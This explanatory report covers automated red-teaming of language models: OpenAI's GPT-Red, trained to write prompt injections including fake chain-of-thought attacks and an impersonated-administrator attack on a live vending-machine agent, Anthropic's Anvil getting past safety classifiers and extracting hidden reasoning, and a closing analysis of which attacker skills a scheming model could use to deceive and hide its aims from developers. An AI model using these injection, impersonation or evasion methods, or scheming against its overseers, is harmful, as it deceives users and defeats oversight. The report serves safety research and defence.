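Before the full run, Wallace and colleagues tested self-play on a smaller scale, using only direct injections. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. The researchers saved copies of both models during training and matched them against one another. Later copies of the attacker did better against almost every copy of the defender, old or new, so the attacker was building up skill rather than just adapting to its latest opponent.

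They also found that defenders trained in self-play improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could query the defender and refine its attacks. When only the attacker was trained, it did well against the defender it had practised on but worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat itself, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues had found.

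Self-play against one defender often still produced an attacker with a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them and the attacker had to probe each one for weaknesses. To test this, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight, and many did not work.

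This is good evidence that the attacker tailored its attacks to each defender. It is weaker evidence of variety, because an attacker with only one trick for each defender would produce the same pattern. The other evidence of variety is that the researchers read GPT-Red's attacks and found them diverse, even within a single task.

### The full training run

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack skill tends to rise with general capability, which would favour the same choice. GPT-Red's opponents included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5 itself.

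OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much compute as it had used for the reinforcement-learning part of post-training on its recent GPT-5 models. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a product. It is only part of the training behind a production model, and GPT-Red inherited the rest from GPT-5.5. Even so, safety projects rarely get that much compute.

The researchers also mixed in ordinary tasks from OpenAI's standard training, to preserve instruction-following, honesty and the ability to work with people in Codex, the company's coding tool. An attacker that could no longer follow instructions would be hard to direct, and Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red's attacks were easy to steer with a few examples or some general guidance. The attack tasks reward GPT-Red for writing convincing falsehoods to another model, and OpenAI presumably didn't want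 it to deceive users too. The researchers give no measurement of how honest it remained.

### The comparison with human testers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

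OpenAI built its own copy of the scenarios, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new attacks against GPT-5.1. The goals and settings differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues reported in the announcement that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

GPT-5.5 took the same test without any attack training. When it had to write a single attack without querying the target, it did about as well as the people. With the query tool it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries, and it tended to make more of them.

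Part of the gap between 84% and 13% comes from access to the target and many chances to revise, since these alone lifted GPT-5.5 well above the human rate. The rest comes from training. The people could also make repeated attempts, but they spread them over 13 models, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one. The comparison therefore shows that OpenAI now has a far more productive source of injections than a public competition, but not that GPT-Red would beat a skilled person who had the same tool and plenty of time.

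Wallace and colleagues themselves caution that people might find new scenarios, or whole classes of attack, that GPT-Red would not consider. The test could not have revealed this, because its scenarios and goals were fixed in advance. It covered writing attacks and some invention of methods, but not deciding which failures to look for. In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, describes its strength in similarly limited terms, calling it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work".

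### Data theft and a vending machine

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini, leak data. The test had ten tasks, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. The attackers could move freely between tasks and use what they had learned from one in the next.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones and used fewer tokens for its results. The experiment was small, with ten tasks and three runs per attacker, but it suggests that attack training helps most after the obvious weaknesses are gone. A strong general model can already find those weaknesses, and they will be gone once developers fix what it can find.

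The remaining test used a system that people relied on. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent called Vendy, built by the company Andon Labs. Vendy talks to customers on the messaging service Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a close simulation to practise on, and three objectives:

- cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed;
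- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50;
- cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine by presenting its message as coming from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said in July that new safeguards were being tested. This shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system. A criminal trying to do the same would first need a good enough simulation, which GPT-Red was given.

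### A new class of attack

AutoRISE and *Claudini* left it unclear whether an AI attacker could invent a really new kind of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found a better candidate, which OpenAI calls a fake chain-of-thought attack. The planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, so the target treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, OpenAI researcher Chris Choquette-Choo compared it to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked it.

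These attacks succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. In the smaller self-play experiments, they appeared only late, after the attacker had exhausted simpler approaches, which is consistent with the idea that improving defenders push the attacker to invent new attacks. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was novel when their model found it independently, and they credit outside researchers with discovering it at about the same time.

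The outside discovery shows that people could find the attack too. But GPT-Red's precursor apparently found it by trial and error, while the agents in AutoRISE and *Claudini* had published methods to work from. This is only one case, and imitating a more trusted source is an old idea in prompt injection. Still, it means that OpenAI has delegated more of the work of inventing methods.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists

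GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI included injections written by GPT-Red in the model's reinforcement-learning stage. The researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then used the weaker half for training and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept all the agentic coding tasks out of training, along with one dataset from each broad area, such as web search.

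GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out sets, and up to 89% on the set where it did best. Many attacks still succeeded, though the tests favoured attacks already known to be strong, so the rates don't estimate ordinary risk. The Next Web reports that GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on an older GPT-5 model and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6.

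In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). These rates are not directly comparable with the 84% that GPT-Red scored against GPT-5.1. The 84% is a share of scenarios, whereas the GPT-5.6 rates are successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender, as OpenAI explains in the system card.

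If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 3.77% success rate per attempt would mean that attacks succeed in about 85% of scenarios within 50 attempts. The true figure is probably lower because scenarios differ in difficulty. The improvement is still real, since the attack success rate, measured in the same way, fell with each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. The tests ran without the extra safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products.

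After the researchers corrected one grading error, none of the human-written attacks in the competition's dataset worked on GPT-5.6. This result is less informative about GPT-5.6's robustness than the tests with GPT-Red, because people wrote the competition attacks against older models and could not adapt them to the new one.

The gains on direct injections were larger. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts. It had a sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. Resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

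A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more or doing less. Wallace and colleagues tested for this and found that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities had not declined and that it did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

### How much of the gain came from GPT-Red

OpenAI did not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, which would have shown directly whether those attacks made the model more resistant. GPT-5.6 is also more capable than its predecessors, and Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets usually resist attacks better.

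Jailbreaks offer a rough comparison because they had a smaller part in GPT-Red's training, and the attacks that OpenAI describes adding to GPT-5.6's training were injections. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests. If greater capability had been the main reason for the gains on injections, jailbreak results would likely have improved somewhat too. This supports the case for GPT-Red but doesn't settle it, because OpenAI regards its jailbreak results as provisional.

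The older tests in the system card fit the same explanation. They place known injections in material from connected services, such as email, or in search and function-call results.

| Share of known injections resisted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | – | 91.0% |

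The first row jumps at GPT-5.2, when precursor attacks were first used, according to the paper. But many other things changed between these models, and the second row rises more evenly. The best causal evidence is still the small-scale experiment, in which defenders trained by self-play became more robust than those trained against fixed attackers. Together, the results make it likely that trained attackers account for much of the improvement on injections.

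GPT-Red supplied both training material and tests, which is a further concern because a defender can learn one attacker's style and stay weak against others. The held-out datasets reduce this concern, but most of them contain GPT-Red's own attacks. TechRepublic similarly called for independent tests on other applications.

OpenAI scaled the method further for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections, again averaged over queries, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts the failure rate to about an eighteenth of its previous level. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

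Wallace and colleagues call this a flywheel. Each attacker makes the next production model more robust, and a more robust model gives the next attacker better practice. Attackers have now made several production models in a row more robust. Training the next attacker may become harder, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and an attacker that fails 9,999 times out of 10,000 learns very little from most attempts. Including older defenders in training can provide some rewards, but an attacker doesn't learn how to beat the newest model by practicing on them.

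### Where GPT-Red is weak

GPT-Red trained less on images, jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than on single-message text injections. It can use an image generator, and in one task it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt containing a planted web address, but its published successes are mostly in text. Meta had built GOAT around multi-turn conversations, so GPT-Red, though more powerful, does not simply replace the earlier systems.

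OpenAI covered jailbreaks in other ways. For GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Internal and external expert testers also looked for gaps. By September, the company was also using GPT-Red to write jailbreak tests. Another attacker, whose output OpenAI had kept out of training, wrote half of each test set. Astra resisted both kinds of attack well, and it did better than earlier models against adaptive multi-turn attackers that differed from those in its training.

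SiliconANGLE reports that human testers will continue to cover multi-turn and image attacks, where GPT-Red has gaps. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked promising but that she expected human expertise to remain very important. OpenAI also describes GPT-Red in its announcement as one part of its testing, alongside people, outside organisations and monitoring.

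For GPT-Red, people still decided what an attacker could plausibly control, converted the ordinary tasks, wrote the rewards and checked for cheating. Models had taken over writing the attacks, much of the search for methods and most of the judging. Repair, which DeepMind had left to people in 2022, was also partly automatic, because the attacks went straight into the training of the next model.

### Keeping the attacker inside the company

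OpenAI has not released GPT-Red and keeps it separate from the models it deploys. Wallace and colleagues explain that this keeps the malicious skills OpenAI deliberately trained into GPT-Red away from people who would misuse them, and that production models can still become more robust by training on its attacks. The separation also matters for the order of handing over research, because the model trained to attack is not the one that does OpenAI's other work. Anthropic faced the same choice with its own automated attacker, which it reported on that autumn.

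The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on GPT-Red, *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026), classes the model as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly cause harm but had not done so. An AI system generated the entry's text, which carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The classification is reasonable for a dangerous tool in private hands, but it adds no evidence about how dangerous the tool is.

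The protection gained by keeping GPT-Red secret depends on how easily others could build the same thing. Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review that training such an attacker was "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do", and few organisations could match the compute or the large collection of realistic tasks. But the basic method is now public, and Liu and colleagues have published the code for their smaller system. GPT-5.5, given only a way to query its target, also did far better than the human testers, although the version that customers use may refuse such work. Withholding GPT-Red therefore protects more against its hardest attacks than against automated attackers in general.

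The decision prevents outside researchers from running GPT-Red on other companies' models or checking OpenAI's results with the attacker that produced them. OpenAI has partly addressed this by having Gray Swan, the security company behind the 2025 competition, test GPT-6 Astra with its own attacks.

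## Autumn 2026: Anthropic's automated attacker outperforms its bug bounty

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a competition that had already ended. Anthropic instead set a goal in advance, which was to beat the participants in its bug bounty by a deadline. The bounty pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and an earlier round, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.

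Bounty participants attack the classifiers that check users' messages to Claude and its replies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company trains these classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. For example, the rules allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain tightly controlled chemicals. The first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

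### The goal and the result

Anthropic set the goal on February 19, 2026. It wanted to have, by January 1, 2027, an internal way of finding jailbreaks that matched or exceeded the collective ability of all its bug bounty participants (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). It expected to face more sophisticated attackers than its existing tests could simulate, including large state-sponsored teams. It had "moderate confidence" of success and thought the method would probably involve a lot of automation.

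Between April 20 and September 11, bounty participants attacked Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic's automated system then tried the same eight questions on three generations of the classifiers. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs of question and classifier, and tied in the other. This took it 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months of bounty time. The system finished on October 6, and Anthropic (2026) reported the result two weeks later in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals.

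In November Anthropic published a longer account of the system, which it calls Anvil. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi), summarises that account in detail.

### What the comparison measures

Comparing Anvil with the best human submission on each pair is demanding in one way, because each pair's best submission could come from a different participant. But the best submission was sometimes weak. In one bounty round, according to Zhidongxi, people found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Apparently nobody found one for the remaining four. If that round was part of the comparison, as the dates and the eight questions suggest, Anvil could win those pairs with any working jailbreak.

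The difference in time is also smaller than it looks. "Weeks to months" is how long the bounty was open. The people in that round worked a combined 430 hours over more than seven weeks, about as much as one and a half full-time workers. Anvil ran many copies of Claude at once, and Anthropic's roadmap gives no figure for what that cost. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests, so volume doesn't explain the whole result.

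The 24 pairs are not independent tests, because the same eight questions recur on three related classifiers, and a jailbreak that works on one generation may work on the next. If the pairs were independent and the two sides were equally good, the automated attacker would win all 23 decided pairs about once in 8 million tries. If we count only the eight questions, an equally good attacker would win all eight once in 256 tries, which is still unlikely enough to discount luck as the explanation.

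A more serious weakness is that Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the severity of the findings. A reply can contain anything from a vague hint to detailed help, and the field has no settled scale for rating severity. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again after a withdrawal in June, it published only an early draft of a severity framework for jailbreaks. The result would be much more convincing if an independent panel scored both sets of findings without knowing which came from Anvil. However, Anthropic was reporting that its own production classifiers could be beaten within two days, which it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

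Anvil and the bounty participants may also have had different access. Anvil has tools for probing the scores a classifier gives a request, which help in the same way as the token probabilities that GPT-Red often receives. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and UK government testers refined their attacks after the company gave them such scores. If bounty participants saw only whether a request got through, some of Anvil's advantage comes from better information.

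The completed test was also narrower than the goal, which covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons. The published comparison covers only the biological ones. Beating bounty participants also does not establish that Anvil is as good as the state-sponsored teams that Anthropic had in mind.

### How Anvil searches

Anvil, which grew out of an earlier Anthropic system called the Investigator Agent, starts many separate Claude sessions that attack the target model and its classifiers in parallel. In each session, Claude sends a request, examines the outcome and decides what to try next. Researchers supply the questions and the threshold for a serious finding. They can also supply starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or making it in a foreign language, but Claude does the rest of the planning.

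The tools seem to matter a great deal. Anthropic's best previous internal attacker could rewind a conversation and try again, but it couldn't probe classifier scores and had no tools for exploring complex strategies. With a similar budget, it succeeded on 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil succeeded on 118. Some of that gain could come from a better underlying model, if the two systems ran on different versions of Claude. Anthropic found that Anvil usually succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude, which matches the trend Panfilov and colleagues found in open models.

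Anthropic also checked whether Anvil found the same kinds of attack as people did. Claude read samples of Anvil's and people's attempts on the biological questions, described the strategies and sorted them into 54 groups.

- Both sides used 30 of the strategies, and Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of these.
- People alone used 18, with a median score of 0.38.
- Anvil alone used 6, with a median score of 0.65.

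By this count, people tried 48 kinds of attack and Anvil tried 36. Comparing only each side's best results ignores this difference, which matters to a developer who wants to fix as many vulnerabilities as possible. The 18 strategies that only people used scored low, but that doesn't prove they were poor ideas. Anvil usually scored higher than people when both used a strategy, so it might also do better with some of these. Researchers could test this by giving Anvil those strategies to start from.

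The counts are rough because they depend on which attempts were sampled and how Claude distinguished one strategy from another, but they are better evidence about invention than OpenAI's comparison. Anvil used six strategies that did not appear in the sampled work of its human competitors, though they may exist elsewhere.

Anthropic separately compared universal jailbreaks, which are more dangerous than single successes because attackers can reuse them. It compared the best two of the few candidates that participants submitted in the latest bounty with three from Anvil. Anvil's jailbreaks had both a higher average severity and a higher maximum severity.

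### Cyberattacks in a simulated environment

An attacker only had to extract dangerous information to pass the biological test. In cybersecurity, Anvil had to get a protected model to carry out a whole attack in a simulated environment without setting off its classifiers. Anthropic used four sets of tasks, two of them internal. ExploitBench V8 has 41 tasks based on old flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and ExploitGym uses old flaws in open-source software.

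Anvil got Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks despite the model's safeguards, though the safeguards slowed the work. Most tasks took between 1,000 and 10,000 messages with the safeguards, compared with between 100 and 1,000 without them, and the largest increase was 28-fold.

These message counts are more useful than a success rate because an attacker that gets through nearly every time has a success rate close to 100% against good and bad safeguards alike, while the number of messages it needs still distinguishes them. Someone who must send thousands of messages to complete one task also gives the developer many chances to notice. Anthropic's roadmap has a separate goal of automating investigations that look for patterns of misuse across many users and interactions.

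To compare Anvil with people, Anthropic invited outside experts to attack six tasks on each of four versions of its models. They tried 22 of the 24 combinations and reported success on 11. Anthropic found from the records that in nine of these cases the experts had used a helper model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Its rule required the protected model to do every step itself, so only two successes counted. Anvil succeeded on all 24 under the same rule, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to first succeed on each.

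The strict rule makes sense for measuring a safeguard, because otherwise the helper may be doing the dangerous part. But a criminal would willingly use a helper. If the experts didn't know about the rule, or didn't think it important, they had good reason to take the easier route, and two successes would understate their skill. Even on the generous count, they succeeded on half of the combinations they tried, while Anvil succeeded on all of them. Anvil also succeeded on further ExploitBench and Firefox tasks that the experts had failed.

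### Extracting hidden reasoning

Anthropic partly hides from users the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, which competitors could use to train their own models. Classifiers are meant to keep this reasoning from leaking. To test them, Anthropic wrote tasks in mathematics, science and programming, and Anvil tried to make the model reveal its reasoning on them. Anthropic scored each leak for completeness and counted those above a set threshold as substantial.

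Anvil's first substantial leak came after 435 requests. Human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many, over more than 27 hours. That is roughly one request per second, which is too fast to type, so the experts must have been running scripts. The comparison is therefore between Claude choosing each request and people using software to send requests in bulk. A scripted request takes very little thought, and the experts had no particular reason to send fewer.

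The ratio of 235 is also imprecise, because each side's first success is a single event. If every request had the same small chance of working, the first success would come within a tenth of the average wait about 10% of the time. A better measure is that Anvil had found working attacks for at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first success. In total, the experts sent about 2.04 million requests and Anvil about 132,000. The worst leaks on each side were similarly severe, so Anvil's advantage here was in efficiency and coverage.

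### From findings to better safeguards

Anvil can take about a day to evaluate a new version of the leak classifiers. Anthropic shortened this to three hours with a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. The shorter test ranked versions of the safeguards in the same order as the full evaluation. Developers can therefore learn within hours whether a change to a classifier has made it harder to beat.

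Anthropic tracked the improvement by replaying fixed attacks, letting Anvil adapt to each new version, and measuring how often attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded in real traffic.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests until half of Anvil's sessions had a substantial leak, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
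| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The classifier's misses on fixed attacks fell by a factor of almost 80, but an attacker that adapts needed only about three times the resources to beat the newer versions. A developer who tested only with old attacks would greatly overestimate the improvement.

Anthropic acknowledges that not all of the fall in real extraction can be credited to Anvil, because the company introduced other protections in the same period. The attempts in real traffic may also have changed. Still, the safeguards that did better against Anvil also did better against actual users, so the tests appear to measure something relevant.

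It is less clear how much of the repair Claude does. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as a system that both searches for jailbreaks and designs better safeguards. But the work in Zhidongxi's summary is mostly finding weaknesses and comparing versions of a classifier, which helps people design safeguards but is not itself design work.

Skye and Eam tried automating repair. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol a small open model whose refusals had been removed, and 12 hours to make it safe again without making it useless. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote its own training examples, retrained the model and checked each version on 338 questions. The researchers held back another 337 questions until GPT-6.1 Sol had committed to a final version, the same precaution that exposed false progress in *Claudini*.

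### Tests from outside the company

In June, while Anthropic was still running its bounties, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 &amp; Opus 4.8 models*. Franco tried 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using four families of automated jailbreak. Three judge models then re-examined every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that a majority confirmed.

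The panel removes many false successes. If each judge wrongly approves 5% of the failures it sees, and their errors are independent, a majority wrongly approves only about 0.7%. Language models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller. The procedure can also miss successes, because the panel never saw attempts that the first check had marked as failures.

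Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from methods that adapt to the target's replies, as PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning do. The strongest adaptive search succeeded on more than 11% of requests against Opus 4.8. This result comes from someone with no stake in Anvil, and it agrees with the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks in Anthropic's leak tests.

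The rate is far below Anvil's, but the attackers had very different budgets. Franco made hundreds of thousands of attempts in total, or somewhere between 25 and 130 per harmful request, divided among two models and four families of attack. Anvil sent an average of about 2,800 messages for each of the hardest cybersecurity tasks. The studies also covered different harms and mostly different models, so they can't show how much better Anvil is than the methods Franco used.

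UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has also developed a fully automated attack that got past deployed classifiers from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Directing Claude or training an attacker

OpenAI used a large amount of compute to train GPT-Red to attack. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's existing ability to reason and act as an agent, together with tools, starting strategies and many parallel attempts. Anthropic doesn't disclose in its roadmap whether it gave the attacking Claude any special training, and there is no mention of any in Zhidongxi's summary. Nobody has published a test of GPT-Red and Anvil on the same targets. GPT-Red has been used mainly for prompt injections and Anvil for getting past classifiers, so we can't tell from their results which approach produces the better attacker.

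If Anvil does use an ordinary Claude model, each more capable Claude can become a better attacker without a separate training run. But Anthropic then can't confine the skill to one internal model, the way OpenAI tries to with GPT-Red. It can still restrict who uses the skill. When Anthropic enabled the attacking model's safeguards, they blocked up to 97% of red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. The safeguards would therefore usually stop a customer who asked the public version of Claude to do Anvil's job. Someone with a capable open model wouldn't face those safeguards, although their attacker would be weaker than Anthropic's best.

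Anthropic doesn't treat red-teaming as work to hand over last. In its roadmap, the company wrote that its systems could plausibly automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expected to have finished "world-class internal red-teaming," among other things, by then.

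## What attacker models learn, and how much of it scheming would need

People who want red-teaming to be the last research task handed over to models worry that a model trained to attack other models learns much of what it would need to scheme. That depends on which abilities attacking and scheming share, and which of those the training rewards.

Attacking a model takes at least four abilities, all of which a schemer could use against its developers. Scheming would also require four things that an attacker doesn't need.

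| Ability | In a red-teaming attacker | In a schemer | Do published set-ups reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a response | Guesses which wording the target will accept | Guesses what its developers will notice and believe | Yes |
| Writing misleading text | Disguises a request or an instruction | Explains away suspicious behaviour | Yes |
| Adapting after failure | Revises an attack that did not work | Changes its approach after coming under suspicion | Yes, with many cheap tries |
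| Devising methods | Finds a new kind of attack | Finds a new way to mislead people | Sometimes |
| A goal of its own | Receives a new goal with each task | Pursues one goal that nobody gave it | No |
| Concealment from its own overseers | Hands its work to them | Hides its aims from them | No |
| Consistency across situations | Starts each task afresh | Keeps up one false appearance everywhere | No |
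| Judging when to act | Attacks because the task is to attack | Waits until it is likely to succeed | Barely |

The answers in the last four rows follow from how developers organise the work. Hiding its intentions from OpenAI would not help GPT-Red, because OpenAI sets its goals and checks every attack it submits.

The two halves of the table overlap a little. When GPT-Red plants an instruction in an image, Wallace and colleagues want the image to look natural enough that the target does not notice. In Liu and colleagues' self-play game, the attacker plans in private reasoning that the defender never sees and the game's judge does not grade. Both setups reward the attacker for hiding something from its opponent, though the developers can read all of it.

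GPT-Red also decides when a draft is good enough to submit, which gives it a little practice at judging when to act. But a bad draft uses up only one query, while a schemer that failed once might not get another chance.

### What training adds to prompting

A general model can already attack other models when prompted, so attack training matters only for what it adds to that ability. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a paper from NVIDIA, measures the difference. The researchers took attack goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, then trained Qwen3-8B on some of the goals and kept others for testing.

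For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and criteria for success. The attacker's instructions included the examples and disguises, and it had to write the attack. Its reward was 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, and −0.2 for output with no readable attack.

The attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on new prompts for the goals it had trained on, and from 21% to 29% on goals it had not trained on. A version trained against a different target reached 38% on the goals it had not trained on. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have been limited to the kinds of failure the attacker had practised causing.

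The contrast is less certain because the two comparisons used different judges. A language model with written criteria scored the familiar goals, much as in training, while garak's own rule-based detectors scored the new ones. Every attacker scored zero on some new goals because the larger model had changed the goal when it wrote the instructions, so transfer may be better than measured. However, success on some of the new goals peaked before training ended, while success on the familiar ones was still rising, which suggests that the attacker was becoming more specialised.

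The larger model supplied disguises at test time too, so the NVIDIA attacker mainly learned to carry out suggested methods and got little practice devising them.

In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained attackers on requests for which prompting had failed to produce a jailbreak. The requests asked for instructions for making weapons, explosives or illegal drugs. For their main test, the researchers chose requests on which an attacker with its refusals removed, but without reinforcement learning, had failed thousands of times. Such requests are hard to train on because almost every early attempt scores zero.

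Their solution was to start with an easier target. They trained a set of weight changes, ΔW, that stopped the target from refusing, and then took those changes away in steps. The target at level k had the weights

W_k = W₀ + (k/K) × ΔW,

where W₀ is the original target and K is the number of steps, usually five. Training began at k = K, where the target refused almost nothing. The attacker, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, moved down a level whenever its average score reached 60 out of 100, until it faced the original target at k = 0.

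The researchers compared this curriculum with direct training on the original target and with an earlier method, the propensity bound. That method samples answers from a target with weakened refusals and adjusts the reward to account for how likely the original target is to give the same answers. They tested 12 combinations of request and target, with three runs of each method.

The curriculum did best in all 12, while each of the other methods had appreciable success in only one. Against gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the curriculum's attackers succeeded on 26% to 61% of single attempts, depending on the request. Against Google's Gemma 4, they succeeded on less than 1% to 50%, and some runs never succeeded. Training can evidently produce attacks that an untrained attacker would be very unlikely to find by trying repeatedly.

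The researchers also trained attackers on eight requests at once and tested them on 39 others.

| Success per attempt on 39 new requests | Gemma 4 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

Here the propensity bound did better than the curriculum, and direct training was enough against gpt-oss-120b. Burzyński and colleagues think a mixture of easy and hard requests may itself act as a curriculum. Two of the three directly trained attackers had almost no success against Gemma, so the other attackers' high scores must come largely from what they learned in training.

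These attackers transferred their skill much better than NVIDIA's did, probably because the new requests resembled the old ones. All 47 asked for dangerous technical instructions, whereas NVIDIA tested different kinds of failure. The strategies that Burzyński and colleagues inspected were also similar, even when the attackers had trained separately on different substances. Many cast the target as an expert or a teacher, a tactic human jailbreakers had used for years. The training seems to have taught each attacker which familiar approach works on a particular target and how to word it well.

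### Skill in the weights and skill from search

An attacker's success rate depends on both what the model has learned and the search procedure it uses. A scheming model would keep what it has learned wherever it is deployed, but developers could take away the search procedure.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, separated the two unusually well. Their attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, made 120 attempts at each harmful request, in 15 rounds of eight. After each round, the method adjusted a small set of added weights so that the best attempts became more likely. It gave attempt i the weight

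A_i = e^(βr_i) / Σ_j e^(βr_j) − 1/n,

where r_i is the attempt's score and n is the number of attempts in the update. A positive weight makes an attempt like that one more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. As β increases from round to round, the update concentrates on the very best attempts. This suits red-teaming, where a single success is enough.

For comparison, the same attacker made 120 attempts with its weights fixed. Across four targets and three kinds of attacker, updating the weights raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%. One attacker was the plain model, one used ReNeLLM (a published procedure for rewriting requests), and one was Jailbreak-R1, a version of the same model that other researchers had already trained to attack. The table averages each attacker's results over the four targets.

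| Attacker | One attempt | 120 attempts, fixed weights | 120 attempts, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 5.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| Same model with ReNeLLM | 10.0% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 10.1% | 61.4% | 79.0% |

The number of attempts mattered by far the most. Earlier attack training also helped, but a rewriting procedure designed by people helped about as much with one attempt and more with 120. A procedure outside the model could therefore have provided much of what training put into the weights.

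More searching could also replace the updates, but against Llama 3 8B the attacker with fixed weights needed about 17 times as many attempts to match the updated one. The benefit of the updates depended on how attempts were weighted. When Hu and colleagues used the more common weighting, which favours every above-average attempt, success against Llama fell from 66% to 50%, almost the same as with no updates.

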